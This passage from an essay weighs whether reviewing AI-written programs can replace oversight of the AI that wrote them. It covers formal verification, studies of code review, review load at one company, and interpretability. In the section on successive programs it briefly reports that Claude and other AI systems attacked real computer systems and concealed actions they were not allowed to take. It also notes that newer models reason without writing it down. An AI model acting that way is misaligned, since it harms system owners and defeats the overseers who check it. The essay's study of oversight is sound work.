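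Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend this argument to powerful AI in general. They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does. AI could do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, and AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker. A proof checker can be very short; the one for the proof language MetaMath is 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof.

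Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code could run it just as well. AlphaEvolve's compiler rule for reducing program size supports this, since the rule did slightly better than the network Google was using. But they acknowledge that what chatbots and translation systems have learned remains in an "inscrutable black-box form". Nobody knows whether it would fit into code that people could check.

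AI has become much better at the later steps. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI systems asked to write code along with a proof succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safety. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some state must violate it, and a hostile AI might find that state. This is correct for an exact model of a computer, because checking every state would count as a proof. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. AlphaDev's three-item sort was practical to verify only because a few tests were enough to cover every possible list.

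### Replies to Tegmark and Omohundro

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. One analysis the paper cites attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

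The essay also discusses proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless. This would require simulating a human body for years, while in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that the proposals require less, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more practical, though a list of known pathogens wouldn't cover a new one. Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems from the start so that people can verify their safety.

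*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the model of the world it relies on is accurate. It suggests that studying the possible threats directly might be more useful.

These replies weaken plans for proving drones and laboratories safe more than they weaken the case for checking a sorting routine. The requirements for sorting concern only lists, so checking a routine against them doesn't require a model of the physical world.

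### Does one good program tell you about the next?

Two researchers could explain c12, a program FunSearch produced, from its code, but they could understand c14, another of its programs, only through experiments. A reviewer who approved c12 would have learned very little about c14.

The model behind a search system may also do things that its output programs don't reveal. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A reviewer can't tell from a scheduling rule whether the model that wrote it would do such things in another setting.

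Even within a single search, people see only a tiny part of what the model writes. FunSearch ran around a million candidates, and researchers read a handful. A candidate could damage the computer running it before anyone reviews the winning program, so the search needs separate protection, such as running candidates on an isolated machine.

The best reply to this objection is that engineers don't need to trust the system that wrote a program if they check every program before using it. This answers the objection for any program with a complete specification, at least when the question is whether to use it.

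Without one, people have to judge the system partly from a sample of its programs, and the sample may need to be large. Suppose 5% of its programs have a serious fault. A reviewer who picks programs at random and never misses a fault must check 45 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a faulty one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives this figure for a different kind of audit, but the arithmetic is the same. If the reviewer notices only half the faults, the number rises to 91. The sample also goes out of date whenever the developer switches to a new language model.

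### How many faults do reviewers find?

Assuming that reviewers notice half the faults is realistic. In an experiment described in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed five short Java files containing two planted bugs. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although a comment just above the code said they should get it. The other charged the wrong amount for shipping to the UK. Of the 106 reviewers, 26 found both bugs, 50 found one and 30 found neither.

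The order of the files mattered too. When the file with the discount bug came first, 61% of reviewers found it, compared with 36% when it came last. The difference for the shipping bug was similar but smaller, and could have been due to chance.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review code that didn't handle its input safely, a common security flaw. Many who missed the flaw found it once the researchers told them it was there, but 60 people still couldn't.

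*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested whether AI could help developers review code. The researchers planted faults in small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some developers started from a review by ChatGPT and others worked without one. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted faults. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, so the developers who received one added very little. They mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on.

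In a third set of reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted fault and presented it as AI-generated. Developers usually kept the whole list. An AI reviewer that finds every fault would therefore be very useful, but if it misses half of them, people may not find the rest.

None of these experiments used code from AlphaDev, FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. The participants also had no one to question about the code and less time than the LLVM developers, who spent ten weeks on AlphaDev's patch. So we can't use the figures to estimate how many faults the LLVM review would have caught. But they show that a developer's approval is weak evidence if nobody knows how the developer checked the code.

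### Approval without understanding

People can also lose track of code that is supposedly their own. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

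The students with the agent wrote more accurate programs, and wrote them faster, than those without it. The researchers then asked all the students which elements their code contained, what parts of it were for, and how the page would change if they edited it. The students with the agent did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Novices with the agent wrote programs as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less well, so a working program was weak evidence that its author could explain it.

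This result comes from one short task with an older model, GPT-4.1. How well programmers understand code when they write it may also matter less if someone else maintains it later. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers took over programs from strangers, some of whom had used AI assistants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this experiment found no sign that the AI-assisted programs were harder to maintain. The two results are compatible, because a newcomer has to learn the code from scratch whether or not AI helped write it.

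Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student, without letting them use AI to answer. If they couldn't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that part until they could.

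Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". This claim is too strong for programs with a complete specification, or for results a computer can check, such as FunSearch's cap sets. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who installs c14 based only on its benchmark results.

### More code than people can read

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

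| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of lines each reviewer had to check probably more than doubled. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused, but reviewers had the extra work whatever the cause.

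Other studies found similar pressure in open-source projects. Xu (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, reports that after GitHub's Copilot arrived, experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

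### Why a steady revert rate proves little

Despite the thinner reviews at the company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The code may have been as good as before, but people revert a change only after they notice a problem, and they may notice fewer problems if they look less carefully.

The invented figures below show how the revert rate can stay the same while the code gets much worse.

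| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 50 | 200 |
| Faults that somebody notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes that somebody reverts | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Faults that nobody notices | 30 | 160 |

Developers also fix many faults with a new change and leave the old one in place, particularly when later code depends on it. These fixes don't count as reverts. Some faults, such as security holes, may do no visible harm for years.

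He and colleagues also looked for repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see which files each change affected, so they couldn't match fixes to the faults they repaired. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

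### Can AI reviewers and specifications fill the gap?

AlphaEvolve avoids much of this problem because it may test thousands of candidates but return only one. A team can reasonably spend days reviewing seven lines that will run in every data centre. This advantage disappears if the team uses search to produce large amounts of code, as Sakana did with its archive of about 30,000 kernels.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but they may notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4 on 240 pull requests on which people had already commented. It found only 10% of the problems people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems they hadn't mentioned. Newer models would probably do better, so the percentages matter less than the finding that each kind of reviewer caught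 problems the other missed.

Reviewers can't detect some faults unless they know what the program is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of software that schedules aircraft maintenance. An aircraft is due for maintenance when it reaches its limit for either flying hours or flight cycles, but the faulty code schedules it only when it reaches both. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know the rule already or find it in a specification. AI reviewers detected between 0% and 100% of bugs of this kind, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was.

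A written specification would help human reviewers here too, and a proof checker could verify any amount of code against it. Reviewers would then check the specification instead of the code, which saves time only if the specification is much shorter than the code or changes less often.

### Programs that help train their own author

AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing block sizes cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits. This weakens the argument that people can always withdraw a bad program, because deleting the rule would not change any model already trained with it. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in AI-written research code could pass into a trained model, where it might be impossible to detect. Even if somebody found the flaw, the company would have to retrain the model.

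The risk depends on what the program does. The block-size rule only changes how a computer divides up a multiplication, so engineers can check its results against a simpler method before training starts. It can do little to affect what Gemini learns. A program that chose Gemini's training examples or graded its answers would be much riskier, because a small mistake could change the model's behaviour without causing an error message or slowing anything down.

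A correct program can still contribute to a result that nobody has reviewed. For example, 69 successive programs that each cut training time by 1% would together halve it. Each could pass a thorough review, because each would work exactly as claimed. But no reviewer would have been asked whether it was wise to train models twice as fast. Managers or regulators would have to decide that separately, using figures for the whole training process.

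### Examining the network instead

Auditors could try to use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to examine the network that writes the programs. In principle, this would tell them about everything the network might write, including programs it hasn't written yet.

Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of these mechanisms. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. These changes are not surprising, since even the few lines of c14 were hard to understand and a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers.

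Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI tools could extract a trained network's knowledge and convert it into verified code. The change of direction also makes this part of their plan look harder. Asking a model to write the code directly has worked better so far, but this captures only the knowledge that the model can express as a program.

Anthropic monitors models in production with tools that translate some of their internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey says investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. They can't learn that from reading the resulting program, and they may not learn it from the model's written explanation either, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

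An engineer deciding whether to install a sorting routine doesn't need to know what the network was doing when it wrote the routine, because the routine will behave the same way regardless. Someone deciding whether to give the same network access to a company's computers would need evidence about the network itself, and the routine provides almost none.

### A kernel, a rule and a codebase

Reviewing a program works best as a replacement for oversight of the system that wrote it when the program is small, completely specified and easy to remove. The table compares AlphaDev's three-item sort and Google's scheduling rule with a large business codebase written mostly by AI. The company that He and colleagues studied is moving towards such a codebase. Its code had reached about 6.5 million lines by 2026, although people wrote much of it before AI tools arrived.

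| | Sorting kernel | Scheduling rule | Large generated codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 instructions | 7 lines | Millions of lines |
| Specification | Complete and short | Partial, because success depends on future jobs | Scattered across tests, documents and people's memories |
| Harm from a fault | Wrong results in many other programs | Wasted computing capacity | Lost data, security holes or failed services |
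| Removing it | Easy in the library, slower in programs that already contain it | Easy, if the operator keeps the old rule | Hard once other code depends on it |

Of the two small programs, the kernel could do more widespread damage, but it is also easier to verify, so it hardly matters what wrote it. The scheduling rule needs review before installation and monitoring afterward. If the mix of jobs changes and more capacity goes to waste, engineers can see this in their records and switch back to the previous rule.

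No reviewer can read the whole codebase, and no specification covers all of it. The company has to decide which parts a person should review, such as the code that handles passwords or deletes records, and rely on automated checks for much of the rest. It therefore depends far more on how often the AI system makes mistakes, and on whether it makes them in code that nobody reads. Reverting a faulty change may not undo the harm. Deleted customer records have to be restored from a backup, and records exposed to strangers can't be made private again.
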